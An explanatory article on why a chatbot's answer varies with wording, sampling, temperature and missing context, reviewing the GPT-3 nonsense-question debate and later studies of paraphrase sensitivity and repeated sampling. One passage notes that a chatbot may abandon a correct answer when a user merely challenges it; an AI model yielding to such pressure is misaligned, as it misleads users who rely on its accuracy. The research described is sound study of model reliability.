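# How the framing of a question changes a chatbot's answer, and what one answer shows about what the model knows

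## How a chatbot produces an answer, and why one answer is weak evidence

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that converses in ordinary written language. The same chatbot can answer a question well one time and badly the next, depending on the wording, the rest of the conversation, and chance. A wrong answer from a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than a wrong answer from a person.

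### From question to answer

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing how to continue a text. The model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The text the model has to respond to is called the prompt. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The chatbot then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. It repeats this a few hundred times to produce a reply of two hundred words.

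Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the reply so far is "Cooked rice keeps for". The model might give a probability of 60% to "three", 30% to "four" and 10% to "five" (these figures are invented, and a real list would also include many unlikely tokens). Sampling means picking the next token at random according to those probabilities. If ten people send the same question, about six will read "three" and one may read "five". The model then continues from the text that includes "five", so the rest of that reply will tend to fit five days.

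A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which turns 60, 30 and 10% into about 78, 20 and 2%. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, so its answers largely stop varying, but they can still be wrong. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the most probable first token does not always begin the most probable answer. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, an online discussion of an early language model, says that at temperature zero the model can return the same wrong answer every time, even when drawing several answers at temperature 1 and keeping the most probable would nearly always find the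 right one.

The model's context is all the text it can read when it computes these probabilities. This includes the question, the earlier turns of the conversation, and often stored notes about the user and instructions from the company that the user never sees. Small changes to the context can matter a lot. In *GPT-3* (2020), Arram Sabeti had GPT-3 write the openings of stories with the same title and made-up author, and changed only the line above them. Under "Here is an award winning short story", the prose was more polished. Under a line that placed the story on a fan-fiction website, the model made more spelling and grammar mistakes. Sabeti judged the quality by eye, from five samples of each, but the difference is easy to see. The model could write both ways, and the first line affected which way it wrote.

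Given a question, a language model at this stage may well continue with four more questions, since lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further, typically on examples of good replies and on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. This is part of post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international report of that name, describes as a growing focus of efforts to improve AI. Conversational training also gives the chatbot habits. Unless the context calls for something else, it tends to write at a certain length, in a helpful and even tone, for an adult without special knowledge. The reply about rice will probably give a number of days and a tip on reheating, and leave out the microbiology. That omission is weak evidence that the model couldn't explain the microbiology.

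A prompt can easily change the reader that a chatbot's answer is written for. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, Sejnowski (2022) began a GPT-3 prompt with "I am a neuroscientist", pasted in a technical abstract about synapses and asked for a summary that a second-grader could follow. The summary missed some subtleties, but it avoided jargon and impressed Sejnowski's co-authors.

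Many current chatbots also write intermediate text, called thinking, before their final answer. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may not be able to work through a problem with many steps while producing a single token. Writing the steps down adds them to the context, where the model can use them to produce later tokens. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes "reasoning" models as generating and comparing several possibilities before settling on an answer, and links them to better results in mathematics. But the model samples its thinking the same way it samples its answer, so the thinking can also differ each time.

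The question about rice can illustrate the four kinds of change that concern users most. First, a user may reword it. "How many days is leftover rice safe in the refrigerator?" asks for the same fact, but the new wording shifts the probabilities, and three days may become four. Second, a user may add that the rice stood on the counter overnight, which requires a different answer and which nothing in the first message suggested. Third, a user may challenge the reply with "Are you sure? I thought it was a week." That message contains no evidence about rice, but it puts a week into the context, and a chatbot may then abandon a correct answer. Fourth, a user may ask for more detail and only then learn that rice should go into the fridge soon after cooking, because some bacterial spores survive boiling.

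### The GPT-3 dispute, 2020 to 2022

The argument over what such answers prove developed around GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 lacked the conversational training of later chatbots, so people who wanted answers from it had to write a prompt that looked like a question-and-answer session. Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* used the prompt that OpenAI suggested, which contained five sensible questions with correct answers. GPT-3 then answered correctly that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It also answered nonsense questions, giving the sun one eye, counting three "bonks" in a "quoit", and naming Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. Lacker cautioned that the prompt contained no example of a nonsense question and that other prompts could change the behaviour drastically.

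Nick Cammarata of OpenAI put a few lines before the questions, describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. Sabeti then tested a longer version of that prompt at temperature zero, and GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Under Cammarata's own prompt, GPT-3 gave "yo" a 35.91% probability as the first word of its reply about bonks and quoits. It still gave 17.50% to the next most likely word, which led to the invented answer "A quoit has two bonks".

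In Sabeti's test, GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both questions beginning with "how" in the prompt were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a correct answer (the 29 counts this question as a success). GPT-3 also failed on a question about where people learn to play the piano, apparently because the prompt had used rocks learning the piano as an example of nonsense. The model had picked up something about nonsense and something about the surface features of the examples, and it was hard to distinguish the two.

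Gwern Branwen, a writer who had spent weeks experimenting with GPT-3, tweeted in July 2020 that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (preserved in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, a 2020 discussion on the site MetaFilter). Branwen wrote that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed", some other prompt and settings eventually worked.

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." They granted that the error disappeared when they recast the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous and safe mixtures, but objected that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. They also argued that success under one wording doesn't show understanding because, in their view,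 the model had learned only how words go together.

*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) recounts another failure, in which Gary Smith asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and it replied that there was nothing to worry about. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti concluded in 2020 that GPT-3 failed their tests of mathematics, semantics and ethics, but *Imitating Imitation* objected that the mathematics test targeted a weakness everyone already knew about.

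The best-known round of nonsense questions appeared in The Economist in June 2022. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist reported questions he had invented with a colleague, David Bender. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", arguing that the model had no concepts behind its words and gave no sign that it was babbling.

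Within days, someone writing as rictic published a reply, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*. Its prompt told GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". In a single run with default settings, where a coin toss decided whether each question was real or absurd, GPT-3 reliably told the two apart. Sejnowski got the same reversal with a milder instruction, which changed GPT-3's answer about the bridge's journey from a date to "Nonsense". But when a further prompt asked for reasons, GPT-3 also dismissed "How tall is an ant?", saying that ants come in many sizes. Sejnowski considered that answer reasoned, but it could equally be a case of the model wrongly rejecting a real question.

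Ernest Davis, who had written with Marcus, looked for false alarms, where GPT-3 rejects a sensible question as nonsense (Davis, 2022). He suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and gave it three options: answer, say "I don't know", or say "yo be real". The model called it nonsense to ask whether there are as many muses as planets, an odd question with a plain answer. When asked whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address, it said it didn't know. Davis judged the sorting better than chance on a very small sample, but not reliable.

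Commenters on rictic's post made good arguments on both sides. One argued that if Hofstadter asked his questions in a single session, each invented answer stayed in the text and made another invention more likely. Another, on Hofstadter's side, argued that nonsense questions are rare in ordinary writing, perhaps one in ten thousand, so a model needs a firm understanding of what bridges and countries are to reject one without warning. A prompt that warns of nonsense raises the starting odds to something like one in three, and then a superficial clue may be enough, such as Obama and prime numbers appearing in the same sentence. The figures are guesses, but the commenter makes a good point that the friendlier prompt also made the test easier.

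So the replies showed that GPT-3 answering absurd questions doesn't mean it cannot tell that they are absurd. But they fell well short of showing that it understood the questions.

Another comment on the same post reports that a later model, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, handled Hofstadter's questions without any special prompt. Hofstadter also later changed his mind about the technology, as the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records. Some later models still fail to reject nonsense when it is better disguised. Arena, a company that ranks language models, published results in 2026 for 100 incoherent questions built from genuine professional vocabulary. Across 88 configurations, the share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More thinking did not reliably raise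 this share, and in several model families it lowered it. Three models graded the answers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, but the spread is far too wide for problems with the grading to explain. Newer models have since overtaken those on the list.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker's knowledge of a language makes possible, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A student who freezes in an exam performs badly but may still know the subject. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply this distinction to language models and use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failed task as a missing ability. Something other than the ability being tested may have caused the failure, such as an extra demand of the task. *Agentic Large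 Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model without conversational training, which may be unable to reply in the format a test requires but still assign a higher probability to the correct completion than to an incorrect one.

Researchers can therefore study more than the reply. *XCOMPS* (2025), a set of language tests, ranks three methods by how closely they reflect a model's competence. Asking the model directly ranks last, because the wording of the prompt affects the result. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to alternative sentences ranks second, and examining its internal activity ranks first. An ordinary chatbot user can only ask the model directly.

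*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) criticizes the analogy with people. It argues that people stumble over deeply nested sentences because they run out of working memory, and that there is no reason to expect more time or memory to change how current models handle such sentences. That may be right for grammar, but it doesn't apply to the gap in the GPT-3 episode, where adding one line to the prompt led the model to reject the question instead of inventing a date.

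The distinction between performance and competence can also count against a model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that people take good performance as proof of competence just as readily as they take bad performance as proof against it, and gives the example of BERT, an early language model. BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, partly by using a crude rule that often gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The rule was that the second sentence follows if all its words occur in the first.

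Still, a right answer is better evidence that a model can do something than a wrong answer is that it can't. A right answer to a question that would be hard to guess shows that the model can produce that answer in at least one setting. A wrong answer shows only that one wording, in one context and on one draw, failed to bring out the right one. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the ability intact. After a single exchange with a chatbot, there is nearly always such an explanation. This is little help to the person who needed to know about the rice, because they will act on the answer they were given.

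## Asking the same question again or in other words

A user who doubts the answer about the rice can send the question again or reword it. If the answer changes, the cause may be chance in the sampling or the new wording. In an ordinary chat, a reworded question also gets a new sample, so the user can't tell which one caused the change.

Chance alone can often change a chatbot's answer. With the invented probabilities used earlier (60% for three days, 30% for four and 10% for five), two people who send the identical question get the same number of days only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). One changed answer after one rewording is therefore poor evidence that the wording mattered. Researchers can isolate the effect of chance by sending an identical prompt many times, and the effect of wording by setting the temperature to zero and changing only the words.

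A user who wants a fair repetition needs to start a new conversation, since the first answer would otherwise influence the second.

### Sending identical prompts

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, measured how much ChatGPT's answers to true-or-false questions vary by chance. They collected 719 hypotheses from 127 research articles on marketing and management, asked ChatGPT ten times with exactly the same prompt whether each was true or false, and compared its answers with the articles' findings. They ran the test in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed.

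When GPT-5 mini was asked about each hypothesis ten times in 2025, 80% of its answers were right. It was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and gave both right and wrong answers on the other 13% or so. In 2024, GPT-3.5 had given both right and wrong answers on about 20% of the hypotheses, and it had also been wrong every time on 13.9%.

Cicek and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5 mini gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the 719 hypotheses, and they treat this as inconsistency. But it got about half of these, 100 hypotheses, wrong every time. Repeating the question would have warned a user only about the other 95 or so. Going with the majority wouldn't have helped much either, since at most 82.1% of the hypotheses had a majority of right answers, against 80% for a single answer.

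GPT-5 mini made consistent errors because it nearly always answered "true". It was right only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that the articles' data had failed to support. Its overall score was 80%, so the data must have supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, and a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least that much. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a published study can miss a real effect, so some of the answers counted as errors may be correct.

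When a model is asked the same question k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one answer is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails four times in a row is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so pass@4 is 99.8%. Pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

A model that averages 80% over many questions could have an 80% chance on every question, or it could always get the same four-fifths right and always fail the rest. In the second case, pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%, and asking again never changes whether the answer is right. GPT-5 mini was much closer to the second case. It was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, compared with the 11% (0.8¹⁰) expected if it had an 80% chance on every one.

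### Changing only the words

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of wording from chance. They set each model to give deterministic answers, so that an identical prompt should produce an identical reply, and then varied the wording of the questions. The questions came from four public test sets: SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception), GSM8K (school math word problems) and MATH-500 (harder math problems).

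GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases. The instructions for each one included a suggestion about structure, such as reordering clauses or using safe synonyms, or about tone, such as formal, casual or polite. A filter removed paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions had the same meaning, and another model checked that each version implied the other. On GSM8K, about eight paraphrases per question remained. Five people also checked about 1,250 pairs by hand and agreed with the automatic verdicts in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the test set.

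The thirteen models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, two small Llama models from Meta, and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. All date from 2025 or earlier.

For each model, Faghih and colleagues counted how often it was right on the original wording and how often on average over all the wordings. They also counted the questions that it got right on at least one wording, and those that it got right on every wording. These last two figures, any-wording and all-wordings accuracy, are close relatives of pass@k and pass^k, with new wordings in place of new samples. The results for some of the models on TruthfulQA, in per cent, were:

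| Model | Every wording | Original wording | Average over wordings | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 13.1 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.8 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2 | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 44.1 | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B with thinking | 69.8 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 |

GPT-4.1 got 85.7% of the questions right on at least one wording but only 58.5% right on every wording, so its success depended on the wording for more than a quarter of them. Comparing the average score with the score on the original wording doesn't show this, because the two never differ by more than four points.

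GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed when the questions were reworded, but its results on many individual questions did. It got 38.3% of the 1,040 questions right in their original wording. When Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across the wordings of each question, the figure was 38.4%, a difference of one question. Their percentages imply that about 45 questions went from right to wrong or not attempted, and about 46 went the other way. On another 54 or so, GPT-4.1 switched between giving a wrong answer and not attempting one, which doesn't affect accuracy. Altogether the result changed for 145 questions, or 14%.

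The most extreme case is Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small model, on TruthfulQA. It scored 16.9% by either count, even though 23% of its results changed. About half of those changes were again between a wrong answer and no answer.

These switches to and from "I don't know" make up a good part of the instability on obscure facts. GPT-4o declined to answer 55.8% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 63.6% of the reworded ones. Its right answers fell from 19.8% to 17.4%, but its wrong answers fell further, from 24.4% to 19.1%. So if a chatbot answers a question but replies that it doesn't know when the question is reworded, it may only have been close to declining the first time, and the switch isn't strong evidence that the first answer was wrong.

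Rewording also turned some failures into correct answers. Of the questions GPT-4.1 failed in their original wording, it answered 45% on TruthfulQA and 20% on SimpleQA correctly in at least one other wording. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had knowledge the original wording didn't bring out. They suggest that different wordings lead a model to the same stored fact by different routes, but they didn't test this. Some of the successes must be luck, since the model had eight more chances to guess right.

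In mathematics, a model's wrong answers often differ from one another. Faghih and colleagues calculated how often two randomly chosen wordings of a question would lead to different results. For Llama-3 8B on MATH-500, one answer was right and the other wrong about 11% of the time, but the numbers themselves differed 45% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 3% and 5%. If several wordings of a maths problem all produce the same number, that is fairly good evidence that the number is right, because there are many possible wrong answers. Agreement is much weaker evidence on a true-or-false question, which has only one wrong answer.

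The effect of thinking depended on the kind of question. Faghih and colleagues report that thinking made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent on average. For the 32B model, it cut the share of results that changed from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA. But on SimpleQA the share rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, and it rose for the 8B and 14B models too. That makes some sense, since there is little to work out about an obscure date or name. The comparison is somewhat rough because the runs with thinking covered fewer questions (for the 32B model on TruthfulQA, 275 instead of 388).

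A fair amount of the stronger models' apparent sensitivity to wording probably comes from paraphrases that changed the question. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test, also requiring that GPT-5 approve each paraphrase, which raised agreement with the human checkers from 92.4% to about 98%. The share of results that changed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 8B. So the weaker models were sensitive to wording on these problems, while faulty paraphrases may account for a third to a half of the small effect in the stronger ones.

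Faulty paraphrases may also help explain why every model scored lower on reworded GSM8K problems than on the originals, by 3 to 6 points on average. Another possible reason is that the original problems were in the models' training data. Faghih and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the drop, since rewording often turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for all-wordings accuracy on the two mathematics sets. In one table, GPT-4.1 gets every wording right on 70.0% of the GSM8K problems, and in another it does so on 87.2%. The figures for the two factual sets are consistent, and they are the main evidence for a large gap.

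### Having the model reword the question itself

If a model often knows an answer that the original wording fails to bring out, it might do better by rewording the question for itself. Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA. They prompted the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give one final answer. They also told it to say so if it didn't know.

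Six of the seven models gave more right answers this way, which Faghih and colleagues count as an improvement. But for most of them, wrong answers increased much more than right ones. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3% right and from 39.5 to 68.2% wrong, or about nine new wrong answers for each new right one. Qwen-3 8B went from 2.7 to 4.0% right and from 48.3 to 76.3% wrong. Qwen-2.5 7B, which had attempted hardly any of the questions before, went from 0.5 to 1.1% right and from 2.4 to 21.8% wrong.

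The main change was that these models stopped declining to answer. When GPT-3.5 answered, it was right 19% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 15% of the time after paraphrasing, roughly what one would expect if it was now guessing on questions it had previously skipped.

The two strongest models behaved differently. GPT-4.1's share of right answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8%, while its share of wrong answers barely changed, from 50.0 to 50.2%. GPT-4o became more cautious and gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers. Only GPT-4.1's gain looks like recovered knowledge, and it is small. Users can easily ask a chatbot to rephrase the question before answering, but they have reason to doubt a confident answer that follows a refusal.

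### Synonyms, sentence structure and answer options

A paraphrase can change the words, their order, or both. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested the two changes separately. They used a Llama model to make two altered versions of each of three test sets. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the grammatical structure, for example by turning an active sentence passive. They then ran 23 models, from tiny ones to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on all the versions at temperature zero.

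On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. On SQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a passage, the drops were 3.4 and 2.7 points on a score that measures overlap with the correct answer. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with free-form answers marked out of 50, the average drops were 1.3 and 0.5 marks.

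Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammatical structure. The large MMLU figure overstates the effect of rewording a question, though, because the synonyms went into the answer options as well. One of their examples is a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, known for his "hierarchy of needs". In the version with synonyms, the correct option reads "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option changes from "Homeostatic regulation" to "Equilibrium regulation". A well-prepared student might hesitate too, because a technical term and its synonym aren't interchangeable. Kostić and colleagues told the Llama model to leave technical terms alone, but it evidently didn't always do so, and they don't report having people check its output.

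The same flaw could explain why larger models lost more accuracy to synonyms than smaller ones did on MMLU, with a strong correlation of 0.84. Kostić and colleagues read this result as a sign that size doesn't bring stability. But replacing a phrase like "hierarchy of needs" can lower the accuracy of models that recognize it, not of models that are only guessing. Llama-3.2 1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing would give with four options, and lost less than one point. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less than smaller ones.

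Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, looked at the wording of answer options. In many multiple-choice tests, a program computes the probability that the model gives to the text of each option as a continuation of the question. It counts the most probable option as the model's answer, without asking the model to choose one. But a model can give a correct option a low probability just because it would normally word the answer differently. They give the example of a model trained mostly on Brazilian Portuguese, which will favour *ônibus* over *autocarro*, the word for a bus in Portugal.

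To show that the scoring method matters, researchers trained small models from scratch, some on English text and others on a Spanish translation of it, so the models should know roughly the same things. On a set of easy science questions, asked in each model's own language, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. When the two models had to write out their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, so the five-point gap came from how the first test was scored.

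Their remedy, ParaEval, has another model write about five alternative wordings for every option, right and wrong, and scores each option by its most probable wording. This brought the gaps between models with the same knowledge below one point. They also tried rewording only the correct option, which raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points according to the paper's introduction and by about 8 to 14% according to its detailed results. But giving one option the best of six wordings and its rivals only one each can only improve that option's chances, so the fair comparison is the full method, which rewords every option.

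This problem affects published scores, including some that people cite as proof that models are sensitive to wording. Chatbot users don't run into it, because a chatbot answers in its own words.

Users also reword yes-or-no questions by replacing a word with its opposite. "Is this rice safe to eat?" and "Is this rice dangerous to eat?" concern the same information but should get opposite answers. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that many models handled such pairs poorly and that phrases inviting agreement made many of them more likely to answer yes. A user can ask both versions, and if the chatbot answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong.

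### How much of the effect comes from the scoring

The idea that language models are very sensitive to wording comes in large part from a 2023 paper by Melanie Sclar and colleagues. They changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and capital letters, and found that accuracy changed by up to 76 percentage points. People still cite that figure, but it is a maximum, and the models tested are long out of date.

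Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how replies are scored. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six test sets with twelve prompt templates, the standard phrases that surround each question. The results varied a lot between templates when they scored replies in the traditional ways, by the probability of each option or by an exact match with a stored answer. The variation shrank substantially when they had a language model judge whether each reply was correct. Exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses a synonym, and a new template may be enough to make the model choose that synonym.

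ParaEval supports the first half of this argument, about scoring by probability, and Kostić and colleagues' 2026 results on SQuAD support the second. Synonyms lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 4.0 points under exact matching, but by only 1.6 points under a measure that gives credit for answers with a similar meaning. On AMEGA, which tests free-form clinical answers and has no fixed text to match, new sentence structures made a statistically significant difference to the total scores of only 5 of the 23 models, and synonyms to those of 9.

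This objection largely doesn't apply to the changes in individual answers that Faghih and colleagues found. Their models wrote free-form answers, and on the factual sets a grade counted only if at least three of four language models agreed on it. In mathematics, the scoring treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number. Rigid matching can't easily explain why 145 of GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA changed. Hua and colleagues also varied the text around the question rather than the question itself, and looked at how much the scores varied. Faghih and colleagues found small changes in total scores too, so the two papers agree on that point.

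A more serious weakness is that Faghih and colleagues don't report sending the same prompt twice. Commercial models can give different answers to an identical prompt even at temperature zero, because small rounding differences in the computation can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Some of the changes they attribute to wording may therefore be due to chance. Sending each wording several times would show how many. Two of the four judges were also weak models by current standards, and a judge that grades the same answer differently on two occasions would make it look as if the answer had changed.

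When a new wording produces a new answer, the cause may be the wording or chance. The difference matters little to a user who asks one question and wants one right answer, but it matters more for deciding what to do next. If the cause is chance, sending the same words again will show that the answer varies, but if it is the wording, the same words may produce the same mistake every time.

### Current models on easy questions

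The models in these tests are one or more generations old. The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers released on November 24. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, some in plain text and some about a picture. One picture shows several coffee mugs, and the model has to count the ones in front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

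The questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the underlying logic. A new picture with different mugs, for example, may be harder to read than the original, so a failure on it doesn't show that the model is sensitive to wording.

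The test applies pass@k and pass^k to whole families. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can solve a family at least once in four attempts. Family pass^4 measures whether it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which requires sixteen correct answers in total. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

On a single attempt, the best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly. Their family pass@4 was 100%, meaning they solved every family at least once, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%, according to Faisal. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it solved nearly every family at least once. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4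 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to give sixteen right answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its mistakes had fallen at random over all the questions, it would have answered about 70% of the families without an error (0.978¹⁶). It actually managed 92.4%, so its mistakes must cluster in a few families that are difficult for it, while it is almost perfectly reliable on the rest. GPT-5 mini's errors on the business hypotheses also clustered, but it got many of the hypotheses wrong every time. The best current models can solve even their difficult families, so here asking again has a real chance of producing the right answer, though the user still has to recognise it.

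These scores don't measure how often current models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four attempts, so the test consists of questions known to cause errors, plus variants of them. They also chose questions where a failure would look absurd. Faisal reports that human raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, which is below the best models' scores. This single-attempt figure can't be compared with the sixteen-answer score.

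Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. According to Faisal, misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. These shares of the errors depend partly on how many of the questions involve a picture, so they don't mean that a model fails on 73% of pictures.

More thinking helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, probably because the model reasons from what it has already taken from the picture. If it is counting steaming mugs and has missed the steam above one of them, counting again in writing will give the same wrong total. A user who doubts an answer about a picture may therefore do better to send a closer or clearer image than to ask the chatbot to think harder.

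## When the question leaves out facts the answer depends on

Unlike a paraphrase, a new fact can change the right answer to a question. For example, a user who asks whether leftover rice is safe to eat might add that it sat on the counter overnight. A question that lacks such a fact is underspecified.

A chatbot can ask for the missing fact, or assume something and answer. Most chatbots nearly always assume, often without saying so. The answer a chatbot is most likely to give tends to suit the most common kind of asker, or the kind the wording suggests.

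### Two right answers to one question

Suppose someone asks "How long do I have to sue if I was hurt in a car accident?" In England, an adult normally has three years, and a child's three years start at age 18. The limit is normally one year in Tennessee and two in California. But if a city employee was driving the other car in California, the injured person normally first has to file a claim with the city, within six months of the accident.

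A chatbot that replies "two years" has assumed a place and an ordinary private driver. If the user then mentions living in Tennessee, the chatbot should change its answer to one year. The two answers are consistent because each is right for some people. A user who wants to test a chatbot's consistency has to give it the same facts each time.

The first reply could still do harm, because someone in Tennessee who stopped reading at "two years" might miss the deadline. The asker also often doesn't know which facts matter. A person hit by a van in Los Angeles has little reason to mention that the city owned it.

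### How common missing facts are

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, used GPT-4o to label 3,580 questions from five collections that researchers use to compare language models. It labelled 18% as incomplete, such as "What is the best team in the league?", and 2% as ambiguous, such as "What is a transformer?", where "transformer" could mean an electrical device or a kind of neural network. It labelled 19% as subjective and 76% as open-ended, meaning that many different answers would do. A question could get several labels. GPT-4o and two other models all classified 1,881 of the questions (53%) as needing more context.

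Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found a similar share in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, where more than half of 5,000 real messages to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. But much of what is missing in such messages is a preference, such as how long a summary should be. Questions like the one about the accident, where the missing fact decides which answer is correct, are probably closer to the fifth that GPT-4o labelled incomplete or ambiguous.

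Health questions often leave out facts the answer depends on. For *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues collected 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. The average message was 24 tokens long, and 55% of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. In those conversations, the chatbot could have asked for missing facts only in its first reply, though some users might have continued if it had asked.

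### Context changes which answer people prefer

People who compare chatbots' answers also have to imagine who is asking. An answer about the antioxidants in coffee may seem excellent to a judge imagining a healthy reader and unacceptable to one imagining a reader with high blood pressure.

Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens when judges don't have to guess the missing facts. They used language models to write a context for each of the 1,881 questions, in the form of follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up asked whether the user had high blood pressure, and the answer was yes. People and language models acted as judges, comparing answers from three pairs of models, one of which was GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one version nobody saw the context, in a second only the judges saw it, and in a third the answering models saw it too.

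When judges had the context, agreement among them rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points for the language models and 3 to 5 for the people. The share of judgements that rested on surface features such as style fell by 5 to 7 points. The context could also reverse which of two models the judges preferred. A ranking of chatbots therefore depends partly on what its judges assumed about the people asking, and the chatbot that ranks first may not be the best one for a particular user.

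Malaviya and colleagues also examined which users were best served by the answers models gave without any context. These answers tended to suit people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. That would fit a model that answers for a typical English-speaking user without saying so, but human and model judges agreed only weakly to moderately on whom the answers suited, and newer models have replaced all six they tested.

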